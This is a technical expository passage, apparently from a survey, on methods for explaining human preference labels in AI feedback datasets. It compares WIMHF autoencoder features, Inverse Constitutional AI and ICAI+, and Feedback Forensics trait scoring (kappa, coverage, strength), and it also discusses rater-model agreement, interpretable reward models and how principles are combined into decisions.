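This is the source of the 34-point drop for sustainability on Community Alignment. With two responses of equal length, α = 0.71 and β = −1.42 would give this result. The first response wins σ(0.71) = 67% of the time when the second stresses sustainability more, and σ(−0.71) = 33% of the time when the first does. The response that stresses sustainability more therefore wins about a third of the time, not 16% of the time as a 34-point drop from 50% would imply.

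The drop from 50% to 43% looks much smaller because it is for a change of only one standard deviation. The sustainability feature is zero in 87% of pairs, so when it is active, its value is typically almost three standard deviations from zero. Moving from a typical active value on one side of zero to one on the other is a change of about 5.5 standard deviations, which takes the win rate from 68% to 32% according to the first regression.

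Ignoring length, the change in win rate equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so multiplying it by the share of pairs in which the feature is active gives roughly the strength of a principle in ICAI. On Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type adds 19 points to the win rate and is active in 45% of pairs, so its strength is about 0.09. On Community Alignment, emphasis on sustainability has a larger, negative effect but is active in only 13% of pairs, so its strength is about −0.04.

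Each feature has its own regression, so the effects of overlapping features can't be added up. On Community Alignment, the effect of "uses narrative prose, not lists" is −48 points, and the effect of "provides unstructured narrative prose without an outline or letter template" is −35 points. These two features probably reflect much the same preference.

### How well the features predict labels

Movva and colleagues measured how much of annotators' behaviour the features capture by predicting labels from all the feature values together and calculating the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the annotator preferred it than in a random pair where the annotator preferred the second response. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC differs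 from the share of labels predicted correctly; on Community Alignment, for example, a reward model with an AUC of 0.769 got 68.6% of labels right.

Movva and colleagues fine-tuned that reward model from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on each dataset, and they use it to estimate the best achievable prediction. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better on most datasets. The table also includes a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference.

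| Dataset | Features with a valid name | Of these, predict the label | AUC, features | AUC, full embedding | AUC, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |

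The features reach an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model. The features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over random guessing (an AUC of 0.5), which is a lot for about four active features per pair. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a precursor to the paper, found that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

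Results differ widely between datasets. The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The Chatbot Arena figure is high partly because the reward model does poorly there. About two thirds of the average gap between the features and the reward model remains when the full embedding is used instead of the features, so a better autoencoder could close only the other third.

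Wedgwood and colleagues put prediction first by training a neural network to predict the choices of AI annotators and then extracting 32 features from its last hidden layer. AUC rose from 0.61–0.66 to 0.81–0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 features had a name that passed the test. The researchers take the gain in AUC as a sign that the relation between embeddings and choices is far from linear. The network was also given the prompt, which the simpler features did not use, and this may account for some of the gain.

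Good prediction doesn't guarantee that the features resemble annotators' reasons. The match with written explanations in Community Alignment (60.4%, against 33.3% for random inactive features) is better evidence, but the model that judged it was told to ignore direction. The feature "does not discuss AI" therefore counted as a match even if the annotator had enjoyed the discussion of AI. The result shows that the features pick out things annotators noticed, but not that they correctly identify whether annotators liked those things. Inactive features are also an easy comparison, because they describe ways in which the responses do not differ.

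One annotator's explanation did not match the most active feature. The annotator liked a restaurant recommendation in Barcelona because the paella used local, organic and sustainable ingredients, while the feature was about "culturally specific or international framing". Sustainability was relevant to this request and counted in the response's favour, although responses that stress it usually lose.

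Finally, three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated the names of 47 features that predicted labels in five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 names were clear enough to apply to a response, and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues describe this as a "sniff test". It measured clarity and usefulness, so it provides little evidence of whether the names are accurate.

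### The comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues report that WIMHF finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, Reddit and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They ran ICAI with its creators' code and settings, except that they took ten principles per dataset instead of the default five. They took the ten WIMHF features with the largest coefficients. They say the trend is the same with five.

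For each dataset, they entered each method's ten candidates into a separate regression, along with length, and counted the significant coefficients. WIMHF had 43 out of 50, and ICAI had 28. They then put both methods' candidates into the same regression, where a candidate counts only if it adds something beyond the other nineteen. WIMHF kept 34 and ICAI kept 21. On Community Alignment, seven WIMHF features and one ICAI principle remained significant, but on PKU-SafeRLHF, four features and eight principles did.

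This count favours lists whose entries don't overlap, because candidates that pick the same responses split the measured effect and may all lose significance. ICAI scores its principles one at a time and can select several that overlap. The count also treats weak and strong effects equally, so it doesn't show which list would predict labels better.

The candidates also get their values unevenly. For ICAI, a language model reads each principle and votes on every pair, so the regression tests the principle as written. For WIMHF, the regression uses the autoencoder's number, which may predict the label through something the feature's name leaves out. This could matter a good deal, since the average fidelity is 0.33. A fairer test would have the same rater model apply the names and the principles to the same pairs. Movva and colleagues already use names this way when they compare datasets, and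 they find that some preferences conflict.

The lists also differ in content. ICAI tended to produce general principles, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". It missed the preferences about sustainability and luxury in Community Alignment, and the preference for Markdown and the tendency to vote against refusals in Chatbot Arena.

ICAI's ranking explains some of this. A principle against sustainability would have a strength of 0.04, which would rank it level with a principle that applied to every pair and was right only 52% of the time. But the ranking can't explain why Markdown was omitted, because Markdown use differs in almost half of the pairs. The language model may not have generated a principle about it, or the clustering may have discarded one.

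ICAI has also changed since Movva and colleagues first posted their comparison in October 2025. In 2026, Clifford and colleagues confirmed that ICAI's usual prompts often yield principles that apply to almost no pairs or are broad and vague. Their refinement, ICAI+, discards weak candidates early. When a principle is mediocre, ICAI+ gives the language model examples of pairs on which it succeeds and fails, and prompts the model to rewrite it. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with ICAI+, so the ratio of 1.5 applies only to the original method.

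Because WIMHF uses only 32 features, it may miss a rare difference that a language model would detect in a single pair. It also discards any feature that lacks a good name, even if that feature predicts the labels.

### What the embeddings leave out

Movva and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues both remove questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those about mathematics or programming. Annotators may judge responses to these questions mainly by correctness, which text embeddings are unlikely to encode. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are nearly the same text, and the difference between their embeddings would hardly show which is true. WIMHF is therefore poorly suited to measuring how much annotators value accuracy compared with style, which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo wanted to know.

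The filtering also removes conversations in languages other than English, so the results for Community Alignment leave out most of that dataset.

WIMHF embeds only the responses, not the prompt. Including the prompt improves prediction little on average, perhaps because a response often repeats what the user asked for. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" states the user's budget. On HH-RLHF, however, combining prompt and response embeddings in a regression raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. A single coefficient per feature also can't represent a rule that depends on the request, such as "mention sustainability only if it is relevant".

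General-purpose embeddings may also be a poor guide to what people care about. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used surveys in which participants wrote an opinion and then rated statements from 0 to 6. If embeddings reflected preferences well, participants would give higher ratings to statements whose embeddings were close to their own opinion's embedding. This relationship was stronger for embeddings tuned on preferences than for general-purpose ones, most clearly in two surveys about abortion.

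*From Weights to Words* starts with named dimensions to find differences that automatic discovery may overlook. A language model writes reasons for choosing either option, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best matches the resulting scores. For chatbot responses, 15 such directions captured 6% of the variation between embeddings, or 14% of what the best possible 15 directions would capture. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, the directions captured between 47% and 58% of the best possible amount. Some of the missing variation may have nothing to do with preference, because the calculation compares responses drawn at random from the whole collection, and many of them are about different subjects.

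### Explaining a reward model instead of the labels

Sparse autoencoders can also break down the internal states of a reward model. In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* did this for a model with 7 billion parameters to find the features that most raised or lowered the reward.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the autoencoder part of the reward model. They trained it on the internal states of Llama 3 models halfway through the network, discarded the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

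r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

Each weight shows how much the model rewards a feature. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A developer can change a weight to make the model reward a feature more or less, without affecting responses in which that feature is inactive.

This kind of analysis explains what a reward model learned, while WIMHF explains the labels it learned from. The two can differ because a reward model may fail to learn a regularity in the labels, apply it too widely, or have preferences from earlier training. For example, WIMHF can't show whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment would penalise sustainability in a conversation about solar panels.

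A language model's internal states can also contain information that text embeddings lack. *SparseRM* (2025) built a reward model from features extracted from these states and examined the ten most prominent ones for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Four of the ten concerned whether a statement is correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks".

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) combines the two approaches by using a reward model's internal states to study the labels in Community Alignment and PRISM. It estimates the direction in those states that annotators prefer overall and compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Because the reward model already scored some responses higher than others, it also removes the part of the direction that matches this original scoring and examines the rest.

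## Scoring annotators on a shared list of traits

To compare two groups of annotators, researchers need scores for both groups on the same traits. Running Inverse Constitutional AI once per group does not provide such scores, because each run generates its own principles. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tried this on 1,000 MultiPref pairs that both experts and crowdworkers had labelled. No principle appeared word for word in both lists. The run on the experts' labels kept "provides more detailed explanations", while the run on the crowdworkers' labels kept "provides more detailed information". The wording alone doesn't show whether the two groups have the same preference or slightly different ones. VibeCheck, a similar tool by Dunlap and colleagues, had the same problem. It also rescales its scores in every run, so the scores would not have been comparable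 even for traits with identical names.

With a shared list of traits, a rater model marks once which response in each pair is more verbose, more polite and so on. Researchers then compare these marks with the experts' labels and with the crowdworkers' labels. The pairs, traits and marks are the same for both groups, so any difference in the scores comes from the labels. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses a shared list of 21 preference categories in a similar way to compare topics such as computer science and the arts.

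A fixed list can miss relevant traits. On the same MultiPref pairs, ICAI proposed level of detail as a trait, and VibeCheck proposed completeness and technical complexity. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that these may be gaps in their list. The list also lacks sustainability, which mattered a lot in Community Alignment. Their toolkit, also called Feedback Forensics, therefore lets users add their own traits or ones that ICAI discovers.

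### The forty traits

The standard list has 40 traits in five categories.

| Category | Number of traits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 8 | is more verbose; uses more bold and italics text |
| Tone | 10 | is more polite; has a more avoidant tone |
| Engagement and sycophancy | 10 | compliments the user's question; agrees more with the user |
| Safety and harm | 6 | refuses to answer the question; is more offensive |
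| Reasoning and justification | 6 | makes more confident statements; is more factually correct |

Findeis and colleagues chose the 40 traits by hand from research on the quirks of models and annotators, online discussions of models' personalities, and traits that ICAI and VibeCheck had found. They looked for traits that were relevant according to several sources, had worked well in their own experiments, and seemed likely to be informative, though some traits meet only two of these criteria. Because they favoured traits that had already worked well, the share of the 40 that predicts a dataset's labels is probably higher than it would be for arbitrary traits.

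### Marking the pairs

The rater model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the two responses in random order, along with a numbered list of traits. For each trait it answers "A", "B", "Both" or "None", where "None" means the trait does not apply to the pair. The prompt allows "Both" only when the trait is one that a response either has or lacks, and both responses have it. As in ICAI, the rater does not see the label.

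The page for the released marks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, illustrates the format with two short stories about pets. In one, a black cat prowls moonlit rooftops and finds a hidden garden. In the other, a golden retriever finds a lost toy in the park. The annotator prefers the cat story. The rater judges that the cat story also evokes more mystery and has the more adventurous setting, so both traits agree with the label on this pair. It would take many more pairs to show which trait better predicts this annotator's choices.

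The toolkit can also replace the annotator's label with one that always selects a particular model's response. The same calculation then measures how that model's responses differ from those of other models.

### Coverage, kappa and strength

Feedback Forensics calculates coverage and accuracy for a trait just as ICAI does for a principle. A trait with no connection to the labels would still match about half of them, so Findeis and colleagues convert accuracy into Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

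κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, which is the accuracy, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the annotator picks the first response with frequency q and the rater picks it with frequency r, the usual estimate is pₑ = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

This estimate fails when the order of responses in the data file carries information. Suppose a file always lists model A's response first, and the "label" always selects model A. If A's response is more verbose in 80% of pairs, observed agreement is 80%. But the usual estimate of chance agreement is also 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 80%, so kappa is zero even though A is clearly more verbose.

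The rater sees the responses in random order, so if it were guessing, it would pick each response in the file half the time. Chance agreement would then be q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½, whatever the annotator's habits. Findeis and colleagues therefore fix pₑ at 0.5, which gives

κ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

In the example, kappa is now 0.6. The choice of estimate also matters for human labels. In MultiPref, 77% of labels favour the response listed second in the file, and the usual estimate would shrink the strength of "is more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06.

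Strength is kappa multiplied by coverage, as in ICAI. The toolkit computes a 95% confidence interval for each strength by resampling the pairs 10,000 times. It then uses a binomial test to check whether agreement differs from 50%, with a stricter significance threshold because it tests many traits at once.

### Length and numbered lists in PRISM

Accuracy and strength can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. In their work on Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini apply several suspicious-looking principles to 7,490 pairs from PRISM, including "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" and "select the response that provides a numbered list format".

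| Principle | Accuracy | Coverage | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly lengthy | 57.7% | 96.9% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Numbered list | 71.6% | 17.7% | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The numbered-list principle ranks first by accuracy, but it applies to only about 1,330 pairs. It is right on 950 of them and wrong on 380, a net gain of 570. The length principle applies to about 7,260 pairs and is right on 4,190 and wrong on 3,070, a net gain of 1,120. The length principle predicts any single choice poorly, but it has about twice the strength because it applies to almost every pair.

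Kappa measures how annotators react when the responses differ in a trait, while strength measures how much the trait helps to predict across the whole dataset. Ranking by kappa alone can put a rare trait first. On Chatbot Arena, that trait would be "is more offensive", which applies to only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Those pairs may still be the most interesting ones for a safety team. A ranking by strength would make them easy to miss, because the trait's strength is only 0.005.

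Strength also depends on both the annotators' preferences and the responses they saw. Bold and italic text has a kappa of 0.35 in PRISM and 0.13 on Chatbot Arena, but its strength is 0.01 in PRISM and 0.08 on Chatbot Arena. The trait covers 2% of pairs in PRISM, where the short responses rarely contain such formatting, and 60% on Chatbot Arena. Comparing datasets therefore requires looking at kappa and coverage separately. When two groups label the same pairs, their coverage is the same apart from ties, so a difference in strength reflects a difference in kappa.

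The exact wording of a trait also affects its strength, even when two traits look like opposites. When Gemini 2.5 Flash marked PRISM, it picked a more verbose response in 94% of pairs and a more concise one in 79%. The strengths were 0.26 for "is more verbose" and −0.23 for "is more concise", whereas those of exact opposites should differ only in sign. Presumably the rater does not count every shorter response as concise.

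### One trait at a time, or all together

Feedback Forensics scores each trait separately, so a trait can score high just because it often occurs with another trait that annotators prefer. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair has one longer response, and exactly one response has headings and lists. The formatted response is the longer one in 800 pairs and the shorter one in 200. If annotators ignore length and choose the formatted response 75% of the time, they still choose the longer response in 65% of pairs.

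Formatting has an accuracy of 75% and a kappa of 0.50. The longer response wins 75% of the 800 pairs and 25% of the other 200, so it wins 650 of the 1,000 pairs. Length therefore has a kappa of 0.30, although no annotator cared about it.

A joint regression estimates both effects at once:

Pr(first response preferred) = σ(α_L·x_L + α_F·x_F).

Here x_L is 1 if the first response is longer and −1 if the second is, x_F is defined the same way for formatting, and σ again turns the sum into a probability. The formatted response wins with probability σ(α_F + α_L) in the 800 pairs and σ(α_F − α_L) in the 200 pairs. Both probabilities are 75%, so α_F + α_L and α_F − α_L both equal ln 3, or about 1.10. This gives α_F ≈ 1.10 and α_L = 0, so the regression correctly gives length no weight.

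This result depends on the 200 pairs in which the longer response is the one without formatting. If the longer response were always the formatted one, the data would determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 1.10. A rule about length, a rule about formatting and any mixture of the two would then predict the labels equally well.

The separate score is still useful because winning responses in this dataset tend to be longer, so a chat model trained on the labels might learn to write at length. The joint coefficient is a better guide to what would happen if a developer made responses longer without changing their formatting, but it depends on which other traits are in the regression. Adding a trait such as "provides more examples" could change the coefficient for length, which makes joint coefficients hard to compare between studies with different lists. With WIMHF, Movva and colleagues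 test each feature separately but hold length constant.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used the joint approach to build a reward model that people can inspect. They chose 13 features, among them factuality, readability, enough detail, bias and repetitiveness. A language model scores each response on each feature separately. The researchers standardise the scores, subtract those of the second response from those of the first, and fit

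Pr(first response preferred) = σ(λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ₁₃d₁₃),

where each d is the difference on one feature and each λ is its weight. They also included response length, which helped on the Reddit data.

With so few weights, a model has little room to overfit its training data. When Go and colleagues trained two such models on separate halves of 20,000 pairs, the two gave more similar scores than two ordinary reward models did. They also had each kind of reward model pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, and asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a random response from the same 16. Claude preferred the compositional model's pick 74% of the time, and preferred the pick of an ordinary reward model built from the same language model 59% of the time. When GPT-3.5 scored the features, the compositional model's figure was 81%. Claude's judgement is only a stand-in for people's,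 but the result suggests that a short list of traits can capture much of the information in the labels. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found features automatically that did about as well as the same number chosen by researchers, and better when there were more of them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, applied a joint regression to explain the choices of people and AI models on Chatbot Arena. They defined 29 properties:

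- 21 basic ones, such as friendliness, clarity and admitting limits;
- five that depend on the request, such as supporting the user's stance, which GPT-4-Turbo rates only if the user has expressed one;
- three that count minor, moderate and severe errors, which GPT-4-Turbo looks for with the help of a reference answer.

GPT-4-Turbo rates both responses from 0 to 3 on most properties, while a word count measures length. The researchers turn each pair of ratings into +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the first response is better, equal or worse, and fit all 29 values together in a Bayesian regression. The regression initially assumes that most weights are close to zero, which keeps weak evidence from producing large effects. The researchers fit it separately for different kinds of request, such as creative writing and advice.

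If a response is better on one property and equal on all the others, it wins with probability σ(α), where α is that property's weight. A weight of 0.5, for example, gives it a 62% chance of winning. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) also fits several attributes together, using mixed-effects regressions, which can account for differences between individual people.

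Li and colleagues disagree with Findeis and colleagues, who made Feedback Forensics, about how to obtain the marks. Li and colleagues tried asking the rater directly which response had more of a property, but the rater reported slight differences on too many properties. Findeis and colleagues prefer the direct question because it is easier to say which of two responses is friendlier than to give friendliness scores that are consistent across thousands of responses.

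### Do rater models agree with people?

All these scores assume that the AI rater recognises a trait when a person would. Feedback Forensics tested this on 101 Chatbot Arena pairs, which two of its authors marked on ten traits without seeing the AI's answers. For each trait, they first decided whether it applied and then which response showed it more. The researchers merged the two sets of marks, treating a trait as not applicable if both people said so or if they picked opposite responses.

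The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one vote per trait as in the main experiments, agreed with the merged marks, and how often the two people agreed with each other. Agreement on the response counts only pairs where both sides marked the trait as applying.

| Trait | Rater and people: does it apply? | Rater and people: which response? | Two people: does it apply? | Two people: which response? |
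|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 82% | 95% | 68% | 89% |
| Is more concise | 59% | 95% | 68% | 89% |
| Has more structured formatting | 81% | 89% | 73% | 92% |
| Makes more confident statements | 67% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| Is more factually correct | 82% | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| Average of all ten traits | 80% | 88% | 82% | 88% |

On average, the rater agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Judging whether a trait applies is harder than judging which response shows it more. For politeness, the two people agreed on whether it applied in 78% of pairs, but this was barely more than expected by chance given how often each said it applied (a kappa of 0.09).

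The rater's weak point is factual correctness. The two people picked the same response 90% of the time, so the trait was clear enough to them, but the rater matched their merged marks only 64% of the time. When Findeis and colleagues took three votes and kept only the unanimous results, agreement rose to 78% for factual correctness and from 88% to 95% on average across all ten traits. They still used a single vote because three cost three times as much.

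The study is small, and some traits seldom apply, so a percentage in the full results can be based on three pairs or fewer. The two people had also designed the method, and no human checked 30 of the 40 traits. Li and colleagues report higher agreement, 93%, for their basic properties, but their test was easier to pass than blind marking because their four checkers saw GPT-4-Turbo's ratings and said whether they agreed.

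The Feedback Forensics web app now includes a comparison of newer raters on the same 101 pairs and ten traits, with AI marks from November 9, 2026. The six models are Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is included as a link to the earlier study. Each model marked every pair twice, with the responses in both orders. Users can view the votes from each order or only those that were the same in both. The second option removes votes that depended on position but lowers coverage. Because the human marks are unchanged, the comparison can show whether newer raters are better at judging factual correctness, but it is still limited by the small number of pairs.

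### How rater errors shrink a score

Even an unbiased rater makes traits look less important than they are. Suppose perfect marks would match the labels with accuracy a, so that the true kappa is 2a − 1. The real rater picks the wrong response with probability e, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Its mark matches the label either when the perfect mark does and the rater makes no error, or when the perfect mark does not and the rater errs. The observed accuracy is therefore

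a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

and the observed kappa is

κ′ = 2a′ − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2a − 1) = (1 − 2e)κ.

If the human marks are always right, 88% agreement means that 12% of the rater's marks are wrong. The factor is then 0.76, and a true kappa of 0.30 appears as 0.23. But people also make mistakes, and if they and the rater erred independently and equally often, 88% agreement would mean an error rate of about 6% each and a factor of 0.87.

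As long as e is below one half, such errors can't turn a preference into a dislike. If two groups label the same pairs, the errors shrink both groups' scores on a trait by the same factor, so the group with the stronger preference still scores higher. Comparisons between traits are less reliable, because the score for a hard-to-judge trait shrinks more and may fall below the score for a trait that matters less to annotators.

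Errors about whether a trait applies affect the scores differently. If the rater wrongly answers "None" on a random tenth of the pairs where a trait applies, strength falls by a tenth and kappa stays the same. If it picks a response at random on pairs where the trait does not apply, kappa falls and coverage rises, but strength is unchanged because the extra correct and incorrect votes cancel out on average.

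The formula for κ′ assumes that errors are independent of the labels, which is doubtful for factual correctness. An error rate of 36% gives a factor of 0.28. The observed kappa for this trait on Chatbot Arena is 0.35, so the true value would be 0.35 / 0.28 = 1.25, but kappa can't exceed 1. The error rate may be an overestimate, since it comes from a small number of pairs. But the rater may also tend to mark the more impressive response as factually correct, and annotators may prefer the same response for other reasons. Such errors raise kappa instead of shrinking it. Findeis and colleagues found that the marks for factual correctness tend to agree with those for structured formatting, verbosity and confidence. They consider these links plausible but suspect that the rater exaggerates them. A joint regression would not solve this problem, because it would use the same marks.

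## From a list of principles to a reproduced decision

An annotator has to pick one response even when one is clearer and the other is friendlier. A list of principles, each with its own score, doesn't specify how to choose between them. That choice requires a method for combining the principles, and Clifford and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the method.

These methods divide the work into three roles. A language model, the discoverer, reads labelled pairs and proposes principles. A rater model votes on each pair for each principle. An executor then turns the principles, or the votes, into one choice per pair. In ICAI, the executor is a language model, so nobody can see how it weighed the principles against one another.

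### One pair, three principles

The invented library from earlier had three leading principles. "Lacks warmth" was right on 9 of the 12 pairs it applied to (75%), "is concise" on 13 of 18 (72%) and "answers the question directly" on 7 of 12 (58%). Suppose a visitor asks whether books can be renewed online. Response A reads "Yes, and I'm so glad you're enjoying it!" Response B sets out the lending conditions in four stiff sentences and mentions the website in the last. The rater model picks A as the more concise and direct response, and B as the one that lacks warmth.

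Majority vote picks A, two to one. Priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, which is "lacks warmth", and picks B.

A third executor could weight each vote by its odds of being right. The two votes for A have odds of 13 to 5 and 7 to 5, which multiply to 3.64, and the vote for B has odds of 9 to 3, or 3, so A wins narrowly. But multiplying the odds assumes that the principles make mistakes independently, and short answers tend to be direct. A's second vote should therefore count for less than 7 to 5, and B might be the better guess. A language model could pick either response, perhaps because it gives less weight to a principle as unusual as rewarding coldness.

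### The same principles, different choices

Clifford and colleagues compared executors on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used six model setups, each built around one language model from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. Each of the 18 combinations of dataset and setup had 520 or 800 training pairs and 128 or 400 test pairs.

For each combination they picked 30 principles one at a time, at each step adding the one that most improved majority vote on the training pairs. This favours principles that correct one another's mistakes, whereas ICAI's ranking often picks near-duplicates. The lists became more varied but no more accurate. In a side comparison using majority vote on test pairs, they scored 61.5%, against 62.7% for lists chosen by ICAI's ranking.

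The table shows results on test pairs, averaged over the 18 combinations. ICAI+ is the refined method, explained below. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with language model, ICAI | Agreement with language model, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
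| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's principles, the language model and majority vote differ by only four points in accuracy, but they choose different responses in 27% of pairs, so in those pairs the reproduced decision depends on the executor. Each pair has only two possible answers, so exactly one executor is right whenever the two disagree. The averages therefore imply that both are right on about 49% of pairs, only the language model on 15%, only majority vote on 11%, and neither on 24%.

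The language model probably has an advantage because ICAI's principles leave so much open. Their coverage on the training pairs averaged about 14%, so only four of the 30 principles produced a vote on an average pair. Majority vote uses only those votes, while a language model can also use its own preferences, which are already a good predictor, as Findeis and colleagues found with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. Some of the 64.5% therefore comes from the language model rather than the principles.

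### The same principle, different votes

The reproduced decision also depends on which model rates the principles. Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models rate them. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both rated it as applicable, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its tables show that this is the figure for ICAI+.) When one model rated the same principles again, its two sets of ratings agreed 87.0% of the time on whether a principle applied and 80.5% of the time on which response it favoured.

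The kappa for agreement on direction is 0.44 between models and 0.61 for one model repeated. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore ordinary inconsistency, which remained even with sampling randomness set to zero. The prompt may contribute, because its instructions to be decisive and to answer "None" only if a rule truly cannot apply produce votes on pairs where the two responses hardly differ.

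Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time. Without it, average agreement rises to 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 agreed 79.9% of the time, about as often as a single model agrees with itself. Capable models may therefore interpret a principle's wording fairly similarly, but a study that uses a cheap rater can measure something different.

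### Filtering and rewriting principles

ICAI+ changes only how principles are discovered. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs, one pair at a time, and discards poor candidates early. In most setups, it discards a candidate if its coverage is below 2% after 50 pairs or its accuracy is below 55% after more than four votes.

If a candidate's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites it to fix the errors without losing the correct votes, usually by adding a condition. The new version then joins the pool for testing. The process stops at 50 accepted principles.

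On AlpacaEval, the original method produced principles such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags". ICAI+ produced a principle to prefer concrete details about features, "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

Average coverage on the training pairs rises from 14% to 51%, so about 15 of the 30 principles now apply to an average pair. The refined principles also lose less accuracy on new data. Their average accuracy falls from 66% on training pairs to 62% on test pairs, while that of the original principles falls from 71% to 60%. A principle that applies to only three training pairs can easily be right on all three by luck. Rewriting seems to matter as well as filtering, because majority votes among rewritten principles do better than those among principles that were only filtered.

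These gains raise majority vote by four points and the language model by only one, leaving majority vote within one point of the language model. A developer can now use majority vote to see how each choice came about without losing much accuracy.

Agreement between raters barely changes. They favour the same response 73.0% of the time, up from 72.2%. They agree on whether a principle applies 80.9% of the time, down from 82.8%, perhaps because a rule with an exception is harder to apply.

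Some refined principles are also very broad. One is to select "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", which is close to "select the better response". Such a principle will have high coverage and decent accuracy on almost any dataset, because the rater model can follow it only by using its own judgement. ICAI+ may therefore have moved some of the hidden judgement from the executor to the rater. This could be checked simply by including "select the better response" as a principle and measuring how much the others add to it.

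### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

The single decision tree has the lowest accuracy in the table, although it looks like the most readable executor. It checks one principle, then uses the result to choose which principle to check next, until it reaches a leaf that names a response. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the low accuracy. If an odd number d of principles each vote for A or B, any decision tree that always reproduces the majority has at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves.

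To prove this, suppose there are five principles and a leaf outputs "A". The path to that leaf must include at least three votes for A. If it included only two, the other three could all be for B, and the leaf would be wrong. At most two votes are therefore free, so the leaf covers at most 2² = 4 combinations of votes. A has the majority in half of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the tree needs at least 16 / 4 = 4 leaves that output "A". By the same argument, a tree for d principles needs at least 2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2) such leaves.

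With 29 principles, the tree needs at least 16,384 leaves, and the actual number is far higher. A tree that reads the votes in turn and stops as soon as one side has won needs 20 leaves for five principles and about 155 million for 29. Letting principles abstain cannot reduce the number of leaves, since the tree must still handle every case in which none abstains. Priority vote needs 2d + 1 leaves, or 61 for 30 principles, because the tree checks the principles in order and stops at the first that applies.

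A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority rule, however the annotators made their decisions. In the experiments, the single tree and priority vote made the same choice on 95.5% of test pairs with ICAI+ principles. If such a tree tests accuracy first and tone only when accuracy doesn't apply, a reader might conclude that annotators put accuracy first, when they may have added up many small considerations that the tree was too small to represent.

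Majority vote is easy to state, but its explanation of any one choice is less satisfying because it is only a tally, such as "nine principles to six". Boosted trees can approximate a count, and they did about as well as majority vote but no better. This suggests that a more sophisticated way of combining the votes would extract little further information from them.

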